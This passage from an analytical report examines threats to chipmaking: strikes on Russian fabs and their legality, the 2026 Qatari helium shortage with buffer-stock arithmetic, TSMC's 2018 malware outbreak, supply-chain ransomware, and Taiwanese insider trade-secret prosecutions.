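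Proportionality is harder to judge from outside. Workers at an arms factory are still civilians, and on the usual reading their deaths count as civilian harm, although lawyers disagree about how much weight they carry. By the governor's figures, six of the seven people killed in March did not work at the plant. If the planners knew they were firing at a shift change, they would have to explain why striking at another hour was not feasible. Air defences or the movements of a target's guards might have dictated the timing, but Ukraine has not published its reasoning, and apparently no court has considered the strikes.

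A plant with mostly civilian customers would have a stronger claim to protection, but it could still be a military objective because the treaty sets no minimum share of military sales. The Voronezh plant says that more than a thousand enterprises in Russia and neighbouring countries use its products, and Proton's customers include the energy company Gazprom, the nuclear company Rosatom and the Defence Ministry. Both plants also make parts for particular weapons, which can be enough to make them military objectives.

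Suppose instead that a fab sells 95% of its chips to car and phone makers and 5% to an army. If the army depends on those chips and cannot get them elsewhere, the fab could still be a lawful target. The case for attacking it is much weaker if the army has large stocks or other suppliers, because the military advantage is doubtful. It is weaker still if the chips are standard products that reach weapons makers through dealers. Article 52 also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian.

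Even if such a fab were a military objective, an attacker would have to weigh the likely deaths among its staff and neighbours against a smaller military gain. Harm to distant customers would count for less, because the proportionality rule covers death, injury and damage to civilian objects, not lost sales or a shortage of cars. Deaths caused by a lack of medical equipment might count if the attacker could foresee them, but lawyers disagree about how far along a supply chain the duty extends.

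The United States has not joined the protocol and holds that industries that sustain an enemy's war effort can also be targets. Under that view, a fab that sold nothing to the army might still qualify because its exports pay for the war. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments reject this view.

### The strikes as a precedent

The campaign is good evidence that a state at war will attack a chip plant more than once. Ukraine hit Kremniy El in October 2024 and again 97 days later, the same time Renesas needed to restore its Naka factory to full output after the 2021 fire. A plant that takes three months to repair may therefore never fully recover during a war. Later strikes on at least five other sites suggest that Ukraine considers the approach worthwhile, though there is no public proof that the strikes have reduced Russia's missile output.

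Kremniy El is a poor guide to how long a leading-edge fab would stay shut. UNITED24 Media says Russian chipmakers use a 90-nanometre process, which the leading companies introduced in the early 2000s. Soha's *Nhà sản xuất vi điện tử lớn nhất của Nga*, a weak source, reports that only Mikron can use even that process. Workers at Kremniy El say they still use Soviet-era machines, according to Frontliner. Older processes generally tolerate more dust and vibration, so a plant like this can probably restart after damage that would keep a leading-edge fab shut. It also has no EUV machines to lose. But sanctions made it hard for Kremniy El to buy spare parts, whereas TSMC could expect help from its suppliers if they could reach it.

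The economic stakes were also much lower than they would be at a leading-edge fab. Kremniy El had $40 million in annual sales, few customers outside the Russian military would have noticed its loss, and Ukraine did not need its chips. A state that destroyed a leading-edge fab would cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips, possibly including its own. Ukraine's willingness to strike Kremniy El is therefore weak evidence of whether another state would accept that loss.

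## Iran's strikes on Qatari gas and the helium shortage of 2026

An attack can threaten chipmaking without hitting a chip plant. In March 2026 Iranian drones and missiles struck gas plants in Qatar, and the war closed the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Together these cut off about 30% of the world's supply of helium, a gas that leading-edge fabs cannot work without. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea had bought most of their helium from Qatar, and analysts expected the shortage to affect them within weeks or months. By late November no fab appeared to have stopped production because of it.

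### Why fabs use helium and why it is hard to store

Helium conducts heat well and reacts with almost nothing. Etching heats the wafer, and an uneven temperature spoils the pattern, so fabs blow helium across the back of the wafer to carry the heat away. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) quotes a South Korean professor of semiconductor devices who says helium has no viable replacement for this job. Fabs also use helium to flush out toxic residue after washing wafers, according to the Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* (2026).

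At Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, 40–50% of the machines use helium, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. The chip industry uses about a fifth of the world's helium supply. Neon could replace helium in some uses but might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*. Chipmakers have little waste left to cut because they already reduced their consumption after earlier shortages, and recycling is still at an early stage, as DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) explains.

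Air contains too little helium to be a cheap source, but some natural gas fields hold much more because helium from radioactive decay in the rock has collected there over millions of years. Plants that make liquefied natural gas (LNG) cool the gas to about −162°C, which liquefies the methane and leaves helium gas concentrated enough to separate at a reasonable cost. LNG is by far the larger business, so helium output depends on decisions about LNG, and a plant that stops making LNG also stops producing helium.

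Most helium travels as a liquid at about −269°C, in insulated containers that cost around $1 million each. A container keeps helium liquid for 35 to 48 days, according to Chan. After that the helium warms up, turns to gas and escapes through pressure valves. The voyage from Qatar to Asia takes several weeks, much of the time available. Helium gas can be stored indefinitely, but few places can hold it. DW counts only four privately owned underground stores in the world, three in Texas and one in Germany. The American government sold its own helium reserve in 2024.

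### The halt, the damage and the partial recovery

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran stopped ships from leaving the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz. On 2 March drones launched from Iran targeted a water tank that feeds a power plant at Mesaieed and an energy facility at Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar makes its LNG and helium. The Qatari defence ministry reported no casualties, according to S&P Global. The state company QatarEnergy stopped making LNG and associated products the same day. It called the halt precautionary, according to Argus' *Qatar stops LNG output after drone attacks* (2026). Two days later it declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from delivering.

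The lasting damage came on 18 and 19 March, when Iranian missiles hit two of the 14 trains (the units that liquefy gas) at Ras Laffan and one of Qatar's two plants for turning gas into liquid fuels. QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, said the two trains would be out of service for three to five years, according to the trade magazine OGN. He also said the undamaged trains could not restart until hostilities ended (El Dahan, Mills and Saba, *Iran attack wipes out 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity*).

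Two of the older trains were running again by early April, according to Reuters' *QatarEnergy Preparing for LNG Production Startup, Sources Say* (2026). This did little for customers because ships could not get out, and LNG exports reached their low point in May. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the fighting. Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of the matter as saying that the undamaged trains could reach full output within a month. American strikes resumed before a month had passed, overnight into 8 July.

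Oil recovered well before LNG. Crude shipments through the strait were back to about 80% of their pre-war level in September, while Qatar's LNG exports were below a quarter of theirs, according to The Jakarta Post's *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war* (2026). Part of the reason is that LNG tankers are expensive and specialised, and Qatar was slower than its oil-exporting neighbours to risk them, according to the law firm Steptoe's *How The US-Iran War Is Shaping Qatar’s Future* (2026). Insurance could add up to $12.5 million to the cost of a modern tanker's single voyage into the Gulf, Hürriyet Daily News' *Insurance costs rise as Qatar’s LNG exports recover* reported.

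Qatar had loaded 41 LNG cargoes in November by the 27th, up from 35 in October and 21 in September, according to The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026). Most of the tankers sailed with their tracking signals off. The newspaper projected exports of 3.3 million tonnes for the month, about half the pre-war level, while analysts cited by Hürriyet Daily News put exports at about 40% of that level. Satellite images showed heat at nine of the 14 LNG trains, the most since the war began, according to TASS's *Qatar’s LNG exports hit highest level since start of US-Iran conflict*.

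Supply was still far from normal going into December. QatarEnergy had extended force majeure for one Italian customer to the end of the year, according to EnterpriseAM's *Sharjah National Oil Corporation completes the first phase* (2026). EnterpriseAM also reported that a new train, part of an expansion planned before the war, should start producing in the first quarter of 2027.

All these figures are for LNG, and helium may have recovered more slowly. Helium leaves Qatar in containers, on different ships from LNG, and about 200 of these containers were stuck in the region when the war began. The operators of Ras Laffan did not answer CBS News' questions about damage to the helium equipment. If helium output has risen in step with LNG, it was at 40–50% of its earlier level in November, but this is only a guess.

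### Why 30% and 14% are both right

Reports on the shortage give two very different figures for the loss. Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium, and for a time nearly all of that was unavailable. The damaged equipment accounted for only 14% of Qatar's helium exports, or 309.54 million cubic feet a year, according to LNG Industry's *QatarEnergy provides production update* (2026).

If 309.54 million cubic feet is 14% of Qatar's exports, its total exports are about 2.2 billion cubic feet, or 63 million cubic metres. Estimates of Qatar's share of world supply range from 30% to 35%, so the damage removed 14% of that, or 4–5% of the world's helium. The other 26–30% of world supply came from equipment that still worked but could not run safely or ship its output.

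The market could probably have absorbed the damage alone, because it had a surplus before the war. Algerie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l’hélium* and Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* give different estimates of that surplus. The table compares Qatar's losses with each estimate, in millions of cubic metres a year.

| | Algerie360 | Edison Group |
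|---|---|---|
| World supply or capacity before the war | 207 | 184 |
| World demand | 176 | 170 |
| Balance after losing only the damaged 14% | Surplus of 22 | Surplus of 5 |
| Balance after losing all Qatari helium | Shortfall of 32 (18% of demand) | Shortfall of 49 (29% of demand) |

On either estimate, there would have been enough helium if the undamaged plants had kept working and the strait had stayed open. The shortage of 2026 therefore resulted mostly from a precautionary halt and a closed shipping route, and it could end long before the repairs are finished. Al-Kaabi said in the autumn that normal operations could resume within weeks of the strait reopening. The loss of the destroyed trains still leaves a smaller surplus to cover the next accident.

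### Dependence in Taiwan and South Korea

The loss fell unevenly across countries. South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, imported about 65% of its helium from Qatar, according to a Fitch Ratings report cited by Chan. China depends on Qatar for more than half of its helium, according to the Qatar Financial Centre.

Taiwan was probably the most exposed of all. Its chipmakers took nearly 88% of their "rare-gas" imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. Rare gases include neon, argon and others, so this isn't exactly the share for helium, although Oman Observer also reports that most of Taiwan's helium came from Qatar. (So did about a third of its natural gas, which would matter more in a blockade.)

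### The forecasts of March and what followed

Phil Kornbluth, an American helium consultant and the most quoted forecaster in March, compared the shortage to a tsunami still a thousand miles offshore. Containers filled before the war were still arriving in Asia, so he expected the shortage to begin some weeks later and to be worst while gas companies moved their containers to other producers. He also told The National that only about half of Qatar's lost supply could be replaced (*Iran war puts endangered helium supplies at risk as Qatar halts exports*, 2026).

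His proposed replacements included 600–700 million cubic feet from a new Russian plant, about 300 million from the store in Germany, and some from American caverns. The first two add up to a little under half of Qatar's exports. But American and European sanctions bar the Russian helium from those markets, and Russia sells much of its helium to China. The German store can be used only once, so it cannot make up for a yearly loss for long.

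Kornbluth was right about prices, at least in the spot market, where helium is sold for immediate delivery and prices are visible. Spot prices doubled within about two weeks of the first attack, according to Gas Processing News' *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain* (2026). By October they had tripled. But spot sales normally make up only about 2% of the helium trade, and most chipmakers buy on long-term contracts, so few of them will have paid triple for all their helium.

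The United States replaced much of the lost supply. CBS News reported that American helium exports had risen by 70% since the war began. By July the United States was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The change of supplier was quick, given that helium needs special containers and is mostly sold under long contracts.

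Asian chipmakers also moved the risk elsewhere when they shifted to US helium (Wang, 2026, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*). Most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming, according to the state's energy authority, and Marketplace puts Wyoming's share of world supply at 20%. An accident there could remove up to two-thirds as much helium as the halt in Qatar did, and the surplus is now gone.

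On 10 July, two days after the fighting resumed, China temporarily banned helium exports. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) took this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risk to supplies to pass quickly. China still imports much of its helium, according to *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (Li, 2026), so it had little of its own to withhold. The ban may have mattered more because it stopped imported helium, some of it Russian, from being resold to China's neighbours.

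Chipmakers were calm from the start. TSMC said in March that it did not expect a significant impact, and SK Hynix told Reuters that there was "almost no chance" of one. These statements prove little because companies have reasons to reassure investors. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant, but this is also weak evidence because a chemist wouldn't necessarily hear.

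The number of silicon wafers used is better evidence. The world's chipmakers took about 7.8 million 300-millimetre wafers a month in the first quarter of 2026 and about 9 million in the third, according to a chart described in Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt*. The third-quarter figure was about 13% higher than a year before. Fabs can buy wafers before they need them, and trouble at one plant might not show in a world total. But a broad cut in output would be hard to reconcile with a rise that large. Memory chips did run short in 2026, but Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* attributes this to demand from data centres.

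Other helium users bore more of the shortage than chipmakers did. Chipmaking needs a fifth of the world's helium, and about 70% of supply was still available with Qatar shut, so there was enough for every fab if other buyers went without. Suppliers usually serve chipmakers and hospitals first in a shortage. Chipmakers can also afford to outbid almost anyone, since helium is a small part of the cost of making a chip and an idle fab is extremely expensive.

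A University of Chicago laboratory that helps develop cancer drugs had no such advantage. Its supplier offered it half the helium it had used the year before, and the staff had to choose which machines to give up. One of Polar Semiconductor's three suppliers also rationed its deliveries. Polar makes chips for car engines, servers and the American military, and is a much smaller customer than TSMC or Samsung.

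### How long a stock lasts

A buffer stock is the inventory that a firm can use while supply is cut. Each day the firm uses some of the input and receives some, and the stock shrinks by the difference. The number of days it lasts is therefore:

**days of cover = stock ÷ (daily use − daily inflow)**

If a South Korean chipmaker has enough helium in stock for 90 days of normal use and loses the 65% of its supply that came from Qatar, it still receives 35% of what it normally uses each day. The stock therefore lasts 90 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = 138 days. If the firm can also cut its use by 20%, the stock lasts 90 ÷ (0.8 − 0.35) = 200 days. The cut adds 62 days because it reduces the daily shortfall by nearly a third.

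The 90-day figure is an assumption. Samsung and SK Hynix declined to tell Chan how much helium they held. Arisa Liu of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research thought in March that chipmakers had enough for several months. Richard Brook, a former executive at the gas supplier Air Liquide, said chipmakers could keep only about a month and a half's worth before it started to warm up.

Brook's figure fits the limits of the containers. A firm that uses its oldest helium first keeps each delivery for about as many days as its stock covers. If it kept 90 days of liquid helium in ordinary containers, they would start venting gas long before it reached the newest ones. To hold a larger stock, a firm needs to store helium as gas or use a supplier with a storage cavern.

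The calculation gives very different answers for the two stock sizes and for different rates of replacement:

| Supply and use | 45-day stock | 90-day stock |
|---|---|---|
| 65% of inflow lost | 69 days | 138 days |
| 65% lost, use cut by 20% | 100 days | 200 days |
| 65% lost, half of that replaced | 138 days | 277 days |
| 88% lost (Taiwan, if its rare-gas share holds for helium) | 51 days | 102 days |

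A firm that replaces half of its lost supply doubles the time its stock lasts, so a 45-day stock lasts as long as a 90-day stock would with no replacement. If the firm also cuts its use by 20%, a 90-day stock lasts 720 days, because inflow almost matches use.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much helium South Korean chipmakers must have found elsewhere. To keep working normally for the 270 days from 2 March to 27 November, a firm that lost 65% of its supply and held a 90-day stock had to receive on average at least two-thirds of its usual supply, so it must have replaced about half of what it lost. With a 45-day stock, it had to replace about three-quarters. Shipments already at sea in March would lower these figures a little. Even so, stocks alone could not have carried such a firm through to November, though they gave it time to find American helium.

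Having three suppliers also protects Polar. If each provided a third of its helium and one halved its deliveries, Polar would lose a sixth of its inflow, and a 45-day stock would cover the shortfall for 270 days. Having several suppliers helps much less if they all get their helium from Ras Laffan, so Kornbluth advised customers to check that their suppliers have diverse sources.

### Whether chipmaking was an aim

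The harm to chipmaking was probably a side effect of Iran's strikes. OGN reported that Iran struck Gulf oil and gas facilities in March after Israel attacked Iranian gas infrastructure, which makes the strikes look like retaliation in kind. Iran attacked even though Qatar had reportedly offered, according to Steptoe, to pause its LNG exports indefinitely if Iran promised to spare Qatari gas plants.

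The pattern of damage also fits an attack on the gas industry. The missiles knocked out 17% of Qatar's LNG export capacity, at a cost of about $20 billion a year in lost revenue, and smaller shares of its helium, naphtha and sulphur. Two Amazon data-centre sites in the United Arab Emirates also came under attack that month, so computing facilities were not exempt, but those attacks are little evidence of why Iran hit Ras Laffan.

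Unlike a state that attacks a leading-edge fab, Iran did not have to weigh the loss of its own chip supply, because sanctions already kept it from buying most advanced chips. It may not have thought about helium at all, and the threat of a chip shortage cannot deter an attacker who does not consider the effect on chips.

A later explosion at Ras Laffan, which damaged the Barzan gas plant, may not have been an attack. Al-Kaabi said the cause was unknown and under investigation, and that exports would not be affected, according to the trade journal JPT.

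### Ukrainian neon in 2022

Chipmakers had lost a major source of gas to a war once before. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped production after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. By common estimates, they supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, the main gas in the lasers of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print most of the layers on a chip, including many of the layers on leading-edge chips. Neon prices rose steeply, but chipmakers relied on stocks, recycling and new suppliers, and avoided a widespread halt in production. Like the loss of Qatari helium, the loss of Ukrainian neon was a side effect of attacks that had other aims.

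Neon was easier to replace than helium. Companies extract it from air, usually at large plants that also supply oxygen to steelworks, so other countries with such plants could add equipment to capture and purify it. It also keeps in ordinary pressurised cylinders. New helium has to come from the few gas fields that contain enough of it, and most of it has to reach the customer before it warms up. Neon prices had also jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, which led some chipmakers to build up stocks and find other sources. Taiwan, by contrast, nearly doubled the share of its rare gases that it bought from Qatar in the four years before the Iran war.

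## Malware and insiders at TSMC

The creators of the malware that stopped some of TSMC's production in August 2018 probably weren't targeting chipmakers, just as Iran probably wasn't when it struck Qatar's gas plants. But TSMC published dates and costs, so the outbreak is useful evidence of how fast a leading chipmaker recovers when its computers fail. The evidence on insiders comes mainly from Taiwan's courts, which in 2026 jailed four former TSMC engineers for stealing secrets, though none of them had tried to stop production.

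### The virus outbreak of August 2018

The virus spread through TSMC's Taiwanese fabs on the evening of Friday 3 August 2018 and hit some much harder than others. By 2 p.m. on Sunday, less than two days later, about 80% of the affected tools were working again, and the company expected the rest to follow on Monday, about three days after the outbreak (TSMC, 2018).

TSMC blamed a mistake in installing software for a new tool, and said no confidential information had been compromised. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, told reporters on the Monday that the virus was a variant of WannaCry, ransomware that had spread by itself around the world the year before. He did not think anyone had targeted the company.

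TSMC first estimated that the incident would cost about 3% of third-quarter revenue and one percentage point of gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs). It warned of late shipments but did not name the affected customers. At the time, it was increasing production for Apple's next iPhones (Fortune, *iPhone Chipmaker Works to Recover After Getting Hit by Computer Virus*, 2018). In its October quarterly results, TSMC (2018) lowered the revenue estimate to about 2% and left the margin estimate unchanged. It had recovered about 75% of the affected shipments before the quarter ended.

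Revenue for that quarter was $8.49 billion, so 2% was about $170 million. Much of that revenue was only delayed. The lasting cost is closer to the lost margin, about $85 million. TechRadar's *TSMC confirms cyberattack and data breach* gives the same figure for the incident.

Two per cent of a 92-day quarter is a little under two days of full production. That fits an outage in which some fabs were only lightly affected and most tools were back within two days. But TSMC's wording leaves some doubt about whether the 2% includes the shipments it later made up. If the 2% covers only the shipments it did not make up, the virus had delayed about 8% of the quarter's shipments, or a week's worth, which is hard to reconcile with a three-day outage.

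TSMC is much larger now than in 2018, so a 2% loss of revenue in a quarter like the one to June 2026 would be about $800 million. With its production lines fully booked, it would also find it harder to make up the lost output. Even so, a repeat of that year's outbreak would be much less serious than a stoppage lasting weeks.

A deliberate attack could disrupt production for much longer. In 2018 the engineers soon identified the virus and could clean the tools and restart. After a targeted attack, they might first have to find out what the intruder had changed and whether he still had access. If the attacker had also damaged machines, repairs would take longer, as they did at Renesas after the Naka fire. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010.

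The outbreak is also weak evidence of how easily an attacker could get in today, because TSMC said at the time that it had closed the security gap and it has since had eight years to improve its defences. The outbreak does show that one mistake with one tool could disrupt several fabs at once, which no fire or contaminated batch of chemicals had done to TSMC.

### Ransomware at chipmakers and their suppliers

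Criminals have deliberately disrupted chip production, though the known cases did not involve leading-edge chips. In July 2020 the European foundry X-FAB stopped production at all six of its sites after a cyberattack. An attack in August 2024 left some plants of the American chipmaker Microchip running below normal levels.

The clearest example of damage spreading through the supply chain began on 3 February 2023, when ransomware hit MKS Instruments, an American company that makes vacuum gauges, power supplies and lasers for chipmaking machines. MKS suspended work at some plants and had trouble processing orders and shipping products. It told investors that the attack would cut its revenue for the quarter by at least $200 million, roughly a fifth of its sales in the previous quarter.

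Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chipmaking machines, expected to lose $250 million of sales in a single quarter because of a cyberattack on a supplier. It did not name the supplier, but press reports identified it as MKS. If the reports were right, Applied Materials expected to lose more revenue than the minimum MKS estimated it would lose itself. This is plausible because a missing part can delay the sale of a machine that costs many times as much.

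These losses came mostly from late deliveries of new machines. Fabs could keep producing with their existing machines, so the immediate effect on chip supply was probably small. The same attack would do more harm if a damaged fab were waiting for replacement machines.

### The current cyber threat

Huang Yen-nun, a former digital affairs minister of Taiwan, thinks cyberattacks could be the most effective way to damage the island's lead in chips. He now heads the information security centre at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. In December 2025 he rated cyber threats as more serious than water or electricity problems, according to Focus Taiwan's *Former digital minister warns TSMC faces rising cybersecurity risks* (2025). He is a cybersecurity expert, and experts often rate the dangers in their own field highly.

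Huang described two main kinds of attacker. State-backed hackers, many linked to China, want to steal secrets about chip design and manufacturing. Ransomware gangs often attack suppliers because even a brief halt in production is expensive. Huang warned that a severe attack might force the company to pay a ransom.

Neither kind of attacker wants to stop TSMC for its own sake. In July 2025, the security company Proofpoint reported that hackers aligned with China had targeted Taiwanese chip companies, their suppliers and financial analysts who follow the industry, most likely to gather intelligence.

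Hackers who break in to spy may be able to use the same access for disruption later. In 2024 American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into American infrastructure to be able to disrupt it in a crisis. No government appears to have published a similar finding about TSMC. That is only modestly reassuring, because a state with such access would have good reason to hide it.

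Many cyber incidents that make headlines have no effect on production. In 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit claimed to have stolen TSMC's data and demanded $70 million, but the data came from a supplier, Kinmax Technology. On 8 November 2026 a hacker offered 6.9 gigabytes of data on current and former TSMC employees for three bitcoins, or about $200,000. TSMC confirmed the leak four days later and said the data matched records held by an outside cloud provider and had nothing to do with its operations or customers (Greig, 2026, *TSMC confirms employee data breach tied to cloud service provider*). It had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems.

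The hacker claimed to have about 46,000 employee records and published a sample covering 499 people, including their addresses, bank accounts and emergency contacts, according to Cybernews' *Chip giant TSMC, hot target for identity theft, confirms data breach*. The low price suggests the seller was an ordinary criminal rather than a state, though a state could also buy the data. The leak did not affect production, but it might still matter for TSMC's security because these details could help someone deceive or pressure employees.

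### The theft of 2-nanometre secrets

Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC's Fab 12 before he joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, a TSMC supplier and the local subsidiary of Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment. Between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). The information included secrets about the etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. Prosecutors said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and sell more of them to TSMC.

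TSMC noticed irregularities during an internal investigation and reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors indicted Chen and two engineers then employed by TSMC that August. In January 2026 they brought further charges against Chen and also charged another TSMC employee, a Tokyo Electron employee and Tokyo Electron Taiwan, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026).

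The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its verdicts on 27 April 2026:

| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer, then at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee who destroyed evidence | 10 months, suspended |
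| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Employer | NT$150 million fine (about $4.8 million), suspended if it pays NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury |

On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, which made their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Wu and Ko had not appealed. Lu's sentence became final later, according to *台積電洩密案／台灣東京威力行銷主管湮滅證據 獲緩刑3年定讞* on the Taiwanese news site UDN.

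Chen Li-ming received the longest term because he had committed five separate offences, according to TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster. The court also considered whether the defendants had cooperated, when they had confessed and whether TSMC had forgiven them. Chen Wei-chieh denied the charges and was the only one of the four engineers whom TSMC did not forgive, which helps to explain why his term was twice as long as Wu's.

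The reports differ on what Chen Wei-chieh leaked. Focus Taiwan refers to a 14-nanometre process, which would be more than a decade old, and UDN to a 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, which would be a generation ahead of 2-nanometre. UDN is probably right. It says the leak involved TSMC's most advanced technology, which would fit the long prison sentence, and TSMC's sales figures from 2018 list 10-, 16- and 20-nanometre processes but no 14-nanometre one.

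The court found that Chen Li-ming had acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. It also found that Tokyo Electron had failed to supervise its employees properly. The Japanese parent company said after the first indictments that it had found no evidence of the 2-nanometre secrets reaching third parties. As far as the court established, no foreign government was involved. A trusted supplier received the secrets.

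### The manager accused of helping China

The other major case does involve an alleged foreign agent. On 20 July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, and asked for a seven-year sentence. *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026) reports that prosecutors say Ding Xiaohu, a Hong Kong national, recruited him through an intermediary. Investigators say Ding had repeatedly visited Taiwan to recruit agents on instructions from a Chinese military office in Nanning.

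Prosecutors allege that between May 2023 and February 2024, Chen and Ding planned a company in China that would analyse materials for the chip industry. Chen wrote a plan, the "Blue Ocean Project", for hiring Taiwanese engineers. He allegedly copied 21 confidential TSMC documents and took them home to impress possible investors. The prosecutors say TSMC discovered this in an internal investigation and recovered every document before any technology reached China.

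Prosecutors say the two men planned to hire people away from Taiwan and also to have recruits "infiltrate Taiwan's semiconductor industry" and send technology back to China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan charges ex-TSMC employee over attempted tech leak to China*. The prosecutors call it Taiwan's first indictment for attempting to transfer trade secrets in nationally protected technologies to China.

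These are still allegations. Chen has admitted taking documents home to study but says he did not give any to Ding, according to UDN. Ding has died, so no court can question him about his motives or who gave him orders. Two days after the indictment, the court ordered Chen held for another three months without outside contact, the Central News Agency reported. No verdict appears to have followed by late November.

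The prosecutors allege attempted theft and have not accused Chen or Ding of planning to damage a fab. The allegation most relevant to sabotage is that a Chinese military office was recruiting people inside TSMC, because an office that can place or recruit an employee to steal could later tell that person to commit sabotage.

### Why thieves want the plant to keep running

Insiders who steal and insiders who sabotage both benefit from permission to enter restricted areas or use internal systems, knowledge of how the plant works, and colleagues who don't question what they are doing. The engineers in the 2-nanometre case had all three. A company that cannot prevent insider theft therefore also has reason to worry about sabotage.

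Thieves and saboteurs have opposing aims, however. Chen Li-ming wanted Tokyo Electron to sell more machines to TSMC, which would have bought fewer if its fab had halted. A competitor that steals a process also benefits when the original plant keeps running, because it can keep learning from each improvement. An unexplained stoppage would bring in investigators, who might find the competitor's source inside the plant.

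A state with a spy inside TSMC has a reason not to use him for sabotage in peacetime. He can supply secrets for years, but he would probably get only one attempt at sabotage before he was caught or lost his access. Chen Li-ming's requests to his former colleagues went on for about two years before TSMC reported them. In a war, stopping production immediately might matter more to the attacker than getting next year's secrets.

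The motives for theft are also a poor guide to who might commit sabotage. People often steal for money or career prospects. Taiwan has accused China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, of secretly recruiting Taiwanese engineers, and earlier reports described Huawei offering TSMC staff up to three times their pay, according to Cybernews. An engineer tempted by a better job can tell himself that nobody will get hurt. Damaging a fab would endanger colleagues and leave the engineer with little chance of a normal career, so a recruiter would presumably find far fewer people willing.

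There appears to be no confirmed public case of an employee deliberately stopping production at a leading-edge fab. That is encouraging, because TSMC alone has around 90,000 employees and has run leading-edge fabs for many years. But a company could keep such a case quiet or report it as a technical fault.

### Standards, monitoring and the National Security Act

After the 2018 outbreak, TSMC and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute led work on a common security standard for chipmaking machines. SEMI, the industry's main trade association, published it in 2022 as SEMI E187. The standard sets minimum requirements for new machines' operating systems, network security, malware protection, and security monitoring. A companion standard from the same year, SEMI E188, responds more directly to what went wrong in 2018, because it covers how suppliers and fabs should check machines for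 malware before and during installation and when servicing them.

Because neither standard is a law, each takes effect only when a chipmaker writes it into its purchase contracts. TSMC is well placed to do this because few equipment makers can afford to lose it as a customer. The benefits arrive slowly, since fabs use machines for many years and E187 is mainly for new ones. Both standards should make accidental infections less likely, but they offer less assurance against attacks by a well-funded state.

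Monitoring has a good record of catching thieves, though often after they have copied something. TSMC's investigation uncovered the 2-nanometre theft. In the deputy manager's case, TSMC noticed irregularities and recovered the documents, but the prosecution came from a separate inquiry into Ding's alleged spy network, according to Hsieh and Kao. The Taiwanese memory maker Nanya had a similar case in 2026 involving a senior engineer who wanted a job at the Chinese memory company CXMT. After he left, Nanya's security staff compared their records and found that he had copied 32 secret documents. Investigators found no sign that he had passed them on, UDN reported.

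Catching the culprit late is much less useful against sabotage than against theft. A company can sometimes recover stolen documents before anyone uses them, but finding out who stopped a fab does not repair it. Identifying the saboteur may still help the company restart with more confidence and discourage others from trying.

Amendments to Taiwan's National Security Act in 2022 created special offences for stealing trade secrets in "national core key technologies", which include chip processes more advanced than 14-nanometre, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026). Someone who steals such secrets for China or another foreign power can get five to twelve years in prison for each offence, and someone who steals them for use outside Taiwan without working for a foreign power can get three to ten. Companies can also be liable, and Tokyo Electron Taiwan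 was the first that prosecutors charged under these rules.

The Nanya engineer's case shows how much a sentence depends on which law applies. A court convicted him under the Trade Secrets Act of intending to use the secrets in China and sentenced him to one year and ten months in prison, suspended for four years. It took into account that he was a first offender, had confessed and had offered compensation, though Nanya refused to settle. Chen Li-ming also confessed and had no proven link to China, but he was sentenced to ten years. However, he had committed more offences, and the secrets in his case were more advanced.

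These trade-secret rules cover the theft and misuse of technology. If an employee damaged a fab, prosecutors would probably need other laws, such as those on destruction of property. Long prison sentences should deter engineers who have careers and families in Taiwan. They would do less to deter someone who expected to leave before the damage was discovered, or who expected China to take control of the island.

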